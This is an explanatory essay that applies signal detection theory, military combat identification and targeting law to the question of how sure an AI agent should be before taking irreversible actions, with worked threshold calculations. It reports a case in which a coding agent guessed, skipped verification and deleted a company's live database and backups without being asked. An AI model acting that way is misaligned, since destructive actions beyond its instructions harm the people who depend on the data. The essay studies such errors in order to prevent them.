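# Confidence thresholds for irreversible AI actions when identification is uncertain

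## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages, and changing or deleting records. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, and the agent often has incomplete evidence about what it is acting on. Researchers have studied the same problem for decades in air defence crews, infantry soldiers and police officers. The problem has two parts: how well the decision maker can tell one kind of object from another, and how much certainty it demands before it acts. Much of the subject's vocabulary serves to distinguish these two parts.

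A warship's radar shows an aircraft approaching fast. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but no reply comes. The aircraft could be hostile, friendly with a broken transponder, or civilian without the military codes. The crew has a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

A software agent might be told to clear out a company's old test systems. It finds a database whose name suggests it was left over from testing, and one command would delete it. But the agent's credentials also work on the live system, so this could be the database that holds the customers' records.

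Something close to the second situation happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* that a coding agent working on a routine task in the firm's test environment deleted the live database.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such choices, sorts every case by whether the object was a target and whether the decision maker acted. A "target" is any object the decision maker should act on, so for the software agent the target is the disposable database.

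| Outcome | The ship's crew | The software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | fires at a hostile aircraft | deletes a test database |
| Miss | holds fire at a hostile aircraft | leaves a test database in place |
| False alarm | fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft | deletes the live database |
| Correct rejection | holds fire at a harmless aircraft | leaves the live database alone |

The consequences differ greatly between the two columns. A miss can sink the ship, while a miss by the agent leaves some clutter and a small storage bill.

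The base rate is the share of true targets among all the cases the decision maker meets. It may be tiny under a busy airline route. Discriminability (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is how far the evidence from targets lies from the evidence from non-targets, in standard deviations. If a company gives its test and live databases similar names and contents, discriminability is low, and a more careful agent can only trade one kind of error for the other. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the object is a target than if it is not.

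The threshold, or criterion, is the amount of evidence or the probability above which the decision maker acts. A worked example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why it has to be measured separately from discriminability, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Two people study 25 faces and then have to pick them out from among 25 new ones. The first gets 84% right on old and new faces alike. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also takes half of the new ones for old, and so gets 74% right overall. Discriminability is the same for both, about two standard deviations. The second person scores lower because they say yes more readily, not because their memory is worse. An air-defence crew that classified radar tracks as the second person classifies faces would shoot down half the airliners.

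The same pattern appears in language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over cases where they should call the tool and cases where they should not, were nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, many of them wrongly.

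Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Dean and Handley (2006), in *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*, sketch curves of this trade-off for an army. As commanders tighten the rules of engagement, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and total losses are lowest at some intermediate level of strictness. They warn that the real curves would be messier, and they also remark that "the most effective way to avoid fratricide is not to fight". The best threshold can be calculated from the base rate and the harm each error causes.

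Dean and Handley add that rules of engagement are guidance and do not determine whether a particular soldier will fire. The threshold people use can therefore differ from the written one. Threshold drift is a gradual change in the evidence people accept as enough in practice, without anyone deciding to change the rule.

Confidence is the decision maker's estimate of the chance that it is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which it proves right. If a well-calibrated operator calls a hundred tracks hostile with 90% confidence, about ninety should be hostile. A single figure can hide how much evidence supports it, since 50% may mean either that strong clues point both ways or that there are hardly any clues. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that an automated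 estimate should convey ambiguity and ignorance along with uncertainty.

A decision-maker can usually defer rather than choose between acting now and never acting. Deferral covers waiting, gathering more evidence, asking a person or taking a reversible step instead. For example, the crew can send a fighter to look at the aircraft, and the agent can ask the engineer who set the task.

### Errors of identity and errors of action

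Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral before engaging it. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) describe a four-stage model that they credit to a 2005 working paper by Dean and colleagues at the British defence ministry. Detection establishes that something of possible interest is there. Classification assigns it to a type, such as an armoured vehicle or a tank. Identification determines its allegiance, and action is the choice of what to do.

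Each stage can fail separately. Dean and Handley describe soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War who mistook two buzzards on a water tower for sentries in a lookout post, an error that came well before any question of allegiance. In their other example, a T-72 tank turns out to be Polish. The T-72 is a Soviet design, so an observer could get the type right and still fire on an ally. The stages can also occur out of order. An intercepted signal may reveal an enemy before anyone knows what is sending it or from where. In the software case, the agent may correctly detect a database and classify it by make and size, but then misjudge whether it belongs to the test system or the live one.

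Dean and Handley built a computer model around these stages. A simulated observer approaches an object and takes a series of glimpses. It gives more weight to the sources it trusts more, then compares the result with what it expected to find. A strong expectation takes more evidence to overturn. The process repeats until confidence reaches a set level, time runs out or stress passes a limit. The confidence level is a threshold in the sense of signal detection theory, unlike the time limit, which forces an identification from whatever evidence has come in so far. Dean and Handley had not yet validated the model, so it is better read as a description of the process than as a finding about it. The model covers identification but not the decision to fire.

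That last omission matters because a correct identification can still lead to a wrong act. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) put 122 Canadian police officers through a staged call to an apartment. A man at the table held a knife to his own throat and threatened suicide. Later he drew a gun and fired at the officer. After the officer shot him, a bystander suddenly pulled out a phone, pointed it and announced that they were filming. The study counted two lethal errors separately. Shooting the bystander was a mistake of fact, and shooting the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife was a decision-making error. At least one of these errors was made by 27% of the officers. A clearer or longer look might have prevented the shooting of the bystander, but not the decision-making error, because the officers who made it could already see what the man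 was holding.

Dean and Handley draw a similar distinction between civilian deaths in war. Soldiers misidentify and deliberately target some civilians, while others die because they are near an enemy target. Better identification cannot prevent the second kind of death.

A person can also make the wrong decision by firing before they have finished judging the target. In a 2017 experiment, *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers saw a series of figures, most of which they were supposed to shoot. They fired at about 40% of the figures they should have spared, whether or not they were mentally tired beforehand. Such errors are usually explained as a failure to hold back a repetitive movement, but it is hard to be sure from the shots alone. In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) describe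 an ongoing dispute about tasks of this kind. Some researchers think people who respond wrongly have not registered what they are looking at, while others think most of the errors come from a readiness to respond, or "trigger happiness".

The PocketOS deletion seems to have involved errors of both identification and action. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the model later wrote that it had guessed, skipped verification and run a destructive command that nobody had asked for. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the guess was an error of identification. The unrequested deletion would have been an error of action even if the guess had been right, so demanding more certainty about identity addresses only the guess.

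### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as burdensome as the harm itself. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, the only loss is the time it takes to restore it. A sent email is harder to undo. Although the sender can send a correction, the recipient has read the original and may already have acted on it. A missile strike on an aircraft cannot be undone.

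How irreversible an action is depends as much on its surroundings as on the action itself. Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* that the call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups, and that a 30-hour outage followed. An agent that considers an action safe because there is a backup also has to identify the backup correctly and know that it will survive the command.

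*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how common irreversible actions are among agents that customers build on Anthropic's Claude models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so the category includes actions in the middle of the scale as well as at its far end. Claude classified each call separately, without seeing the wider system, and Anthropic warns that some of the actions may have been simulations. The small share is a poor guide to the harm, since a single call was enough to cause it at PocketOS.

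### Where the theory comes from

Radar engineers needed a theory of detection because an operator at a noisy screen must decide whether a blip is an aircraft. J. I. Marcum wrote a statistical treatment of the problem at the RAND Corporation in 1947, and by 1954 Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox had worked out the general mathematics. In psychology, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so the lighter of two weights will sometimes really feel heavier. Wilson Tanner and John Swets combined this idea with the radar work in 1954 in a theory of how people detect faint visual signals. David Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) made the approach standard and criticized older methods for confusing what observers can perceive with how willing they are to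 say yes. The theory is now also used to judge diagnostic tests in medicine and classifiers in machine learning.

### What carries over from soldiers to agents

The military literature is useful because it covers irreversible acts taken when identification is uncertain. In simulated shooting experiments, researchers know which figures on the screen were enemies, so they can count all four outcomes: correct and mistaken shots, and correct and mistaken decisions to hold fire. Armed forces also investigate their worst errors at length, as the US Navy did after the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

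Dean and Handley put friendly fire at 10 to 15% of casualties in the two world wars, and at nearly 80% of British combat losses in the 1991 Gulf War. These figures are shares of a force's own losses, and the enemy inflicted very few in 1991, so the increase does not mean that soldiers had become five times worse at telling friend from foe. No one routinely recorded near misses on the battlefield the way air traffic authorities do, so the record lacks most cases in which a soldier almost fired and then held back. Those cases would show how confident soldiers had to be before they fired.

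Laboratory experiments fill that gap but are less realistic. Bryant and Smith's 30 participants were laboratory staff, students and other recruits from local universities, who played a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament*. They knew that about half the figures were enemies, which is information few real patrols have, and they shot between 15 and 25% of the friendly ones. They were not under fire themselves, and even a mild personal risk seems to change behaviour. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants under threat of an electric shock shot more accurately when an opponent drew a gun, and in the larger of the two studies they also more often shot an opponent who had drawn a phone. Military personnel in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* responded sooner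 and with less confidence under such a threat, though they told friend from foe no worse. In this respect an AI agent is more like Bryant and Smith's participants than like a soldier, because a miss does not put its life in danger.

A person's threshold shifts with instructions and incentives, but a model's can depend so heavily on the wording of a prompt that it is doubtful whether the model has a threshold of its own. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models judge whether texts were AI-written, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In 48 of 72 comparisons the threshold moved, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated. Discriminability changed far less, so the theory's central distinction between discriminability and threshold held up reasonably well, but the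 paper concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and the prompt together. Dong and colleagues found that a model's threshold on their test did not consistently predict its threshold on others.

An agent's lean towards acting can also change with an update. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents decline tasks they should not carry out. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, discriminability barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the measured lean towards acting rose from 0.49 to 0.76. A company that updates its agent may, without noticing, do the equivalent of replacing every watch officer in a navy overnight with someone slightly readier to fire.

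Agents also take many different kinds of action. A soldier in an experiment makes one kind of decision, shoot or hold fire, many times, so researchers can estimate a hit rate. Anthropic's sample included agents that retrieved patient records, traded cryptocurrency, patched live web applications and moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory. Each kind of action has its own base rate and consequences, and some are too rare to yield a usable count of hits and false alarms. A threshold tested on database deletions may be quite wrong for moving sodium.

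## Theory: how base rates and costs fix the threshold

Signal detection theory can set a separate threshold for each kind of action. A short calculation takes a value for each of the four outcomes and gives the lowest probability at which acting is better than holding back.

### The probability at which to act

Suppose a ship's crew has studied a radar track and puts the probability that it is hostile at p. Let V_H and V_CR stand for the value of a hit and of a correct rejection, and C_FA and C_M for the cost of a false alarm and of a miss. If the crew fires, the result is a hit with probability p and a false alarm with probability 1 − p. On average, firing is worth

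p × V_H − (1 − p) × C_FA

If the crew holds fire, the result is a correct rejection with probability 1 − p and a miss with probability p. Holding fire is worth

(1 − p) × V_CR − p × C_M

The crew should fire when firing is worth at least as much as holding fire. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p × (V_H + C_M) ≥ (1 − p) × (V_CR + C_FA)

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_CR + C_FA + V_H + C_M)

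Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same rule in terms of odds. The crew should act when the odds that the object is a target reach (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M). The numerator is the difference in value between being right and being wrong about a harmless object, and the denominator is the same difference for a hostile one.

The rest of this section uses one set of invented numbers. A false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 5, and the two correct outcomes count as zero. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 5), or 0.8, so the crew should fire only if it is at least 80% sure. Counting the correct outcomes as zero doesn't limit the example, because only the sums matter, and the 5 can include what the crew would have gained by stopping a real attacker. Changing the units doesn't affect the threshold either, since costs of 200 and 50 also give 0.8.

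The software agent's threshold is much higher. If wiping the live database does a thousand times as much harm as leaving a test database in place, the agent should be at least 99.9% sure before it deletes anything. The formula assumes a choice between acting now and not acting at all. The option to wait or ask changes that comparison.

### The evidence needed to reach that probability

The base rate does not appear in the formula. It comes in when the crew works out p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a track is hostile after the crew has seen the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If b is the base rate, the crew should therefore fire when

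likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − b) / b × (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

Suppose 10% of the tracks are hostile. The odds against a hostile track are 9 to 1 before the crew looks at any evidence, and the cost ratio is 20 to 5, or 4. The evidence must therefore be 9 × 4 = 36 times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one.

Evidence can look suspicious and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it barely changes the odds. The legal scholar Adil Haque describes a case in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Analysts had watched 95 minutes of drone footage over three days. They saw unarmed men open a gate for cars and saw no women or children, and they took this as a sign of "access control" at an Islamic State site. The lack of weapons did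 not seem unusual to them, since fighters at such sites kept their weapons out of sight. But unarmed men open gates at family homes too, and Haque argues that evidence equally consistent with a military and a civilian building brings the attacker no closer to verifying the target.

To turn the required ratio into a cut-off, the theory usually assumes that the evidence forms a single score. For an aircraft, the score might combine its speed, course, altitude and response to the IFF query. Harmless aircraft produce scores that follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hostile aircraft produce the same curve shifted to the right by d′. At a score of x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the hostile curve divided by the height of the harmless one, and its natural logarithm works out as

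d′ × x − d′² / 2

Setting this equal to the logarithm of the required ratio and solving for x gives the cut-off:

x = ln(required ratio) / d′ + d′ / 2

With d′ = 2 and a required ratio of 36, the cut-off is 3.58 / 2 + 1, or about 2.79. 0.26% of harmless aircraft and 21% of hostile ones score that high.

The logarithm also separates the effects of the base rate and the costs, which, as Landy notes, add together on the evidence axis. If hostile and harmless tracks were equally common and both errors equally bad, the crew would put its cut-off halfway between the curves, at 1. The scarcity of hostile aircraft raises it by 1.10, and the higher cost of a false alarm raises it by another 0.69. For an airport baggage screener, the two effects work in opposite directions, because bombs are very rare but missing one is a disaster.

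The table shows what happens to 1,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, under several versions of the example.

| Crew | Likelihood ratio demanded | Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hostile aircraft engaged | Harmless aircraft engaged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, knows that 10% are hostile | 36 | 2.79 | 21% | 0.26% | 21 | 2 | 440 |
| d′ = 3, knows that 10% are hostile | 36 | 2.69 | 62% | 0.35% | 62 | 3 | 253 |
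| d′ = 2, believes that 50% are hostile | 4 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 62 | 41 | 1,004 |
| Never fires | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The best rule available to the crew in the top row lets 79 of the 100 hostile aircraft through, and its total cost is only 12% lower than that of never firing. Lowering the threshold would stop more hostile aircraft but raise the total cost, given how the crew weighs the errors. To do better, the crew needs better evidence. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 triples the number of hostile aircraft it stops and cuts the total cost by more than 40%. The false alarm rate rises slightly, because with clearer evidence a somewhat lower score is enough to make the crew 80% sure.

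About one in ten of the aircraft that this crew engages at d′ = 2 is harmless, although the 80% threshold seems to allow one in five. The threshold is the minimum confidence at which the crew fires, and the crew is more confident than that about most of the aircraft it engages.

### When the crew has the base rate wrong

The third crew in the table has the same radar and the same values as the first. Its only mistake is to believe that half the tracks are hostile. It therefore accepts a likelihood ratio of 4, and about 40% of the aircraft it engages are harmless. Its total cost is twice that of a crew that never fires.

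This crew still believes it is following the 80% rule. At its cut-off, it multiplies even odds by 4 and concludes that the track is 80% likely to be hostile. But the true prior odds were 1 to 9, so the true odds are now 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Nobody could find the mistake by asking the crew how sure it was. Better evidence would reduce the damage but not remove it. With the same false belief at d′ = 3, about 21% of the aircraft the crew engaged would still be harmless, and the total cost would still be slightly higher than that of never firing.

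A change in the base rate changes the evidence needed to reach the probability threshold, but not the threshold itself. If the ship moves to waters where only 1% of tracks are hostile, the crew should still fire at 80%, because each error does the same harm as before. But the required likelihood ratio rises from 36 to 396. With d′ = 2, only about 2% of hostile aircraft would give evidence that strong, so the crew would almost never fire. An order to fire when 80% sure still works in the new waters if the crew estimates the probability afresh, but an order to fire at anything fast, descending and silent on IFF depends on the old base rate and may be badly wrong there.

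Many philosophers hold that moral values should influence how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to argue that nobody can set that demand without information about base rates, because values alone can determine how probable a claim must be but not how much evidence is needed to make it that probable.

People seem to find it hard to adjust their threshold to the base rate. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman use a pilot identifying a hostile aircraft as one example. They expect observers to say yes less often as the share of signals falls from 50% to 10%. That is the right direction, but Landy cites evidence that people are poor at choosing the best criterion when the base rate is far from 50%. People also rarely know the true base rate.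 According to *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, decision makers work from their own estimates of the quantities in the theory, and may not realize they are estimating.

Test results for automated systems can hide the same problem. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, gives a hypothetical example in the *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) of Articles of War, a West Point forum on the law of war. In tests, a drone that hunts armoured vehicles identifies 99% of them correctly, but it also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. A positive identification therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.9. If the drone meets as many armoured vehicles as buses, about 91% of its positive identifications are correct, but if it meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle, only about half are.

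Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night and keeping it away from schools. Avoiding schools, where the buses park, lowers the base rate of buses, and flying at night makes a mistake less terrible because the buses are probably empty. Neither measure improves the drone's ability to tell a bus from an armoured vehicle. If nobody can improve that ability in time, choosing where and when to use the weapon may be the only safeguard left. A company could similarly limit where a software agent can act by giving it credentials that reach only the test system.

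The likelihood-ratio rule holds for evidence with any distribution, but the cut-off formula assumes two normal curves of equal width. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that real data often violate that assumption. This matters most for strict thresholds, which lie far out in the tail of the harmless curve, where observations are scarce. At a false-alarm rate of 0.26%, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless tracks to expect just ten false alarms.

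### Capping the false alarm rate

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published another way of choosing a threshold in 1933. The decision maker sets the highest false alarm rate it will accept, then looks for the rule that gives the most hits within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule is again to act above a certain likelihood ratio. The false alarm limit determines that ratio, so the decision maker doesn't need the base rate and cost ratio required to minimise expected cost.

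Suppose the navy allows its crew to fire at no more than one harmless aircraft in a thousand. The cut-off is then 3.09, and the hit rate is about 14% with d′ = 2 and about 46% with d′ = 3. Radar engineers often fix the rate of one error in this way and then reduce the other as far as they can. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, applied similar reasoning to aviation security, plotting the rate of missed threats against d′ for a fixed false alarm rate.

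A cap on the false-alarm rate is attractive when nobody knows the base rate or when an enemy can change it. Testers can check whether a system meets the cap before deployment by running it on harmless cases alone. The cap also has moral appeal, because each harmless aircraft faces the same small risk however much the navy would gain by firing more freely. That matters when the people harmed by false alarms are not the people who benefit from hits.

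But a cap on the false-alarm rate does not limit the number of false alarms or the share of engagements that are mistakes. If the ship tracks a thousand airliners a month, a crew that uses its full one-in-a-thousand allowance will fire at one of them every month on average. Where 1% of tracks are hostile, about 42% of the aircraft engaged by a crew that keeps to the same cap will be harmless.

The cap also implies a cost ratio, though nobody chose it. At a cut-off of 3.09, the likelihood ratio is about 65. If 10% of tracks are hostile, that cut-off is best when a false alarm is about 7 times as bad as a miss. If 1% are hostile, it is best when a false alarm is only two-thirds as bad as a miss. So if hostile tracks become rarer and the cap stays the same, the rule gives less weight to the loss of an airliner, even though the navy values it as much as before.

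Minimising expected cost is therefore the better method when the decision maker roughly knows the base rate and the same party bears the consequences of both kinds of error. A company deciding how readily an agent may delete its own temporary files meets both conditions. If a mistake would destroy a customer's records, the company is weighing its own convenience against someone else's loss, and a cap on the expected number of such mistakes over a period is easier to defend. The company should revise that cap as the agent's workload grows.

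### Certainty in the law of targeting

Many people will object that nobody can put a number on the cost of killing a civilian or letting an attacker through. Researchers can compute a best criterion in the laboratory because they control the rewards, but even there they need some judgment to set the values. In *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, the researchers had to rank outcomes such as a three-second time-out before applying the formula. A naval officer has no such scale. Lawyers have argued for decades, mostly without using numbers, about how sure someone must be before attacking.

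The central text is Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but it does not define doubt. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the drafting history and finds that the delegates left the required level of certainty unsettled. They rejected an amendment from Belgium and Britain that would have kept the presumption of civilian status until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act.

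States have since filled the gap in different ways. According to Haque's survey for Just Security, the Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain takes a similar view. Britain and France apply the rule only to "substantial doubt" and say it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the standard to depend on the circumstances, including the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would do to either side.

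These positions differ in the threshold they set and in what may change it. Taken literally, the Dutch reading sets the threshold at 100%. No finite cost ratio produces that threshold, and an army with noisy evidence could never reach it, so it would never fire. The Red Cross's list is close to the inputs of the expected-cost rule. The British proviso in effect raises the cost of a miss when soldiers are in danger, which lowers the threshold.

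The United States is not a party to the protocol. Its military defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. In 2013, the Obama administration adopted a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active war zones, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt.

Later presidents loosened and tightened these standards. The first Trump administration replaced the policy in 2017 and, according to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. The White House's declassified *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) kept near certainty about non-combatants but allowed officials to propose exceptions. President Biden's October 2022 memorandum,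 which Kokotakis (2023) describes for Lawfare, tightened the conditions for strikes again. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), President Trump rescinded that memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the change also widened the range of people commanders could target. A wider definition of a target changes which strikes count as false alarms, even if the required certainty stays the same.

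The published rules do not attach a percentage to either phrase. According to the analysis in Just Security, the Obama-era requirement about presence concerned whether a particular person was at the site. Subordinate rules governed the earlier question of whether that person was a terrorist. If analysts are 95% sure that the man in the house is the man on their list, and 90% sure that the man on their list is a fighter, they can be only about 86% sure that they are about to kill a fighter, assuming the two doubts are independent.

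### Whether legal certainty is a probability

Lawyers disagree about whether such standards correspond to probabilities. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer quoted by Just Security, denies that reasonableness amounts to certainty or to "any specific quantum of evidence". He argues that a senior commander with time and good intelligence may have to be almost certain, while a soldier under pressure may act on much less.

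Geoffrey Corn, another specialist in military law, prefers distinct standards of proof. According to Schmitt and Schauss, he borrows them from American rules on searches and evidence. Under his proposal, an attacker needs only reasonable suspicion for an apparent enemy soldier or military vehicle, and probable cause for objects that normally serve civilians. The attacker needs a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting, and something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from active fighting.

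Corn's lowest step, reasonable suspicion, makes more sense as an amount of evidence than as a probability. Read as a probability, it is usually taken to mean well under 50%, which sounds reckless. But in a conventional battle most people in enemy uniform are enemies, and a little evidence added to that high base rate can produce a high probability. Corn writes of a "quantum of information", which fits this reading. His steps would then be closer to likelihood ratios than to probability thresholds.

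Schmitt and Schauss reject both Corn's tiers and any fixed threshold. They suggest instead that an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when the value of the desired effect multiplied by its probability exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The probability of the desired effect has three parts: the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon destroys it, and the degree to which its destruction brings about the desired effect. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of a wrong identification multiplied by the chance that the weapon works.

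The chance that the weapon works is usually the same on both sides when the target is a person, so it cancels out. If p is the probability of a correct identification, D the value of the desired effect, discounted for the chance that the death will not bring it about, and U the value of the unintended harm, their condition becomes p × D > (1 − p) × U. Solving for p gives

p > U / (U + D)

This is the expected-cost threshold with U in place of V_CR + C_FA and D in place of V_H + C_M.

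Schmitt and Schauss argue against applying the formula mechanically, because the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed exactly in numbers. They object to using a single threshold for every attack. Schmitt repeats the objection in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), where he welcomes a change to the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may attack despite "some doubt". They may consider circumstances including the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The expected-cost rule is consistent with this objection, since its threshold changes with the stakes.

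Haque (2012) raises a more serious objection to balancing in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He argues that balancing permits soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians if the target is valuable enough. If the cost of a false alarm stays at 20 and the cost of a miss rises to 60, the threshold falls to 25%, and the crew may fire at someone it believes is 75% likely to be a civilian. Assigning a higher cost to a false alarm doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough cost for a miss can always outweigh it.

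Haque therefore argues that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, whatever is at stake. Above that minimum, the required certainty may vary with the harm an error would cause. Schmitt and Schauss recount his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough, and if they threaten a much larger number, reasonable belief is enough.

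*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) restates the floor as a preponderance of the evidence, roughly a probability of just over 50%. This makes the rule easier to calculate, because the threshold is then the expected-cost threshold or 50%, whichever is higher. The paper also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he applies it again above the floor.

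But Haque's floor also requires something a bare probability leaves out, which is evidence reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. If 80% of the men in a village are fighters and a soldier knows nothing else about any of them, each man is 80% likely to be a fighter, so the rule in the worked example would allow the soldier to shoot them all. Haque's requirement would presumably forbid this, because the soldier has no evidence about any particular man. A cap on false alarms would also forbid it, because the policy kills every civilian man in the village. The best reason not to rely on expected cost alone for lethal actions seems to be that a high base rate can then justify killing someone about whom the decision maker knows nothing.

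### The cost ratio in every rule

The usual reply to the objection about numbers is that any threshold for acting implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states one. Anyone who acts at a probability threshold of t behaves as though acting against a non-target were t / (1 − t) times as bad as failing to act against a target. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad, 90% implies a ratio of 9, and 99% a ratio of 99. A commander who fires when 90% sure and holds fire when 70% sure has an implied ratio between about 2.3 and 9.

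The reply is right about individual decisions, but the implied ratio describes what the commander did and does not justify it. If the commander fires at 70% on a bad day and holds back at 90% on a good one in otherwise identical cases, no single ratio fits both decisions. Someone who accepts Haque's floor refuses on principle to let the ratio fall below 1, however valuable the target is. So the implied ratio is most useful for checking a rule. A commander can work out the ratio the rule implies and ask whether anyone would defend it.

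The numbers also need not be precise. Suppose the true cost ratio in the worked example is 4 but the crew uses 8. The crew fires less often, and its total cost rises from 440 to about 452. If it uses 2 instead, the cost rises to about 466. A twofold mistake in either direction therefore adds at most 6%. Larger mistakes can be serious. The rule multiplies the cost ratio by the odds against a target, so a ninefold error in the costs would do exactly as much damage as falsely believing that half the tracks were hostile.

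Rough figures are therefore enough to show that a rule is bad. A company might tell its software agent to be "reasonably certain" before deleting a database, and find from its logs that the agent deletes databases once it is about 95% sure. If those confidence figures are calibrated, the agent is treating the loss of customer records as only 19 times as bad as paying to store an old test database.

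## Theory: what irreversibility and the option to wait add

A cost ratio of 19, or even 1,000, accounts for the harm of losing customer records but not for the lost chance to act on later information. If the agent leaves the database alone today, it can still delete it tomorrow, after an engineer has looked at it, but once the database is deleted, the engineer's answer can't change the outcome.

### The value of keeping the choice open

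In the earlier example of the ship's crew, a false alarm has a loss of 20 and a miss has a loss of 5. The crew is 90% sure that an aircraft is hostile, which is above its threshold of 80%. Firing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and never firing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Now suppose that in one minute a friendly fighter will be close enough to identify the aircraft for certain. The crew can still fire then, but waiting adds a loss of 0.5 because the ship will have less room to manoeuvre.

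| Choice | Expected cost if the crew learns nothing more | Expected cost if the fighter reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fire an ordinary missile now | 2 | 2 |
| Fire now, with a missile the crew can destroy in flight | 2 | 0.1 |
| Wait a minute, then decide | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A crew that forgets about the fighter sees no reason to wait, because it would only fire a minute later and add 0.5 to its loss. If the crew takes the report into account, the loss from waiting is a quarter of the loss from firing an ordinary missile.

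If the crew can destroy the missile in flight, they should fire at once instead of waiting. They can abort if the fighter reports an airliner, and they then lose only the missile, a loss of 1 in the table. Shooting down an airliner is a loss of 20 with either missile, and the crew is equally sure of the target's identity in both cases. The size of the possible loss therefore can't explain why the crew should wait with one missile and fire with the other.

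Economists use the term "option value" for what the crew gains by not committing itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, calculate it as the value of later information to someone who has kept the choice open, minus its value to someone who has already committed. The fighter's report is worth 2 to a waiting crew and nothing to a crew that has fired an ordinary missile, so the option value is 2. To a crew that has fired the other missile, the report is still worth 1.9, so the option value is only 0.1.

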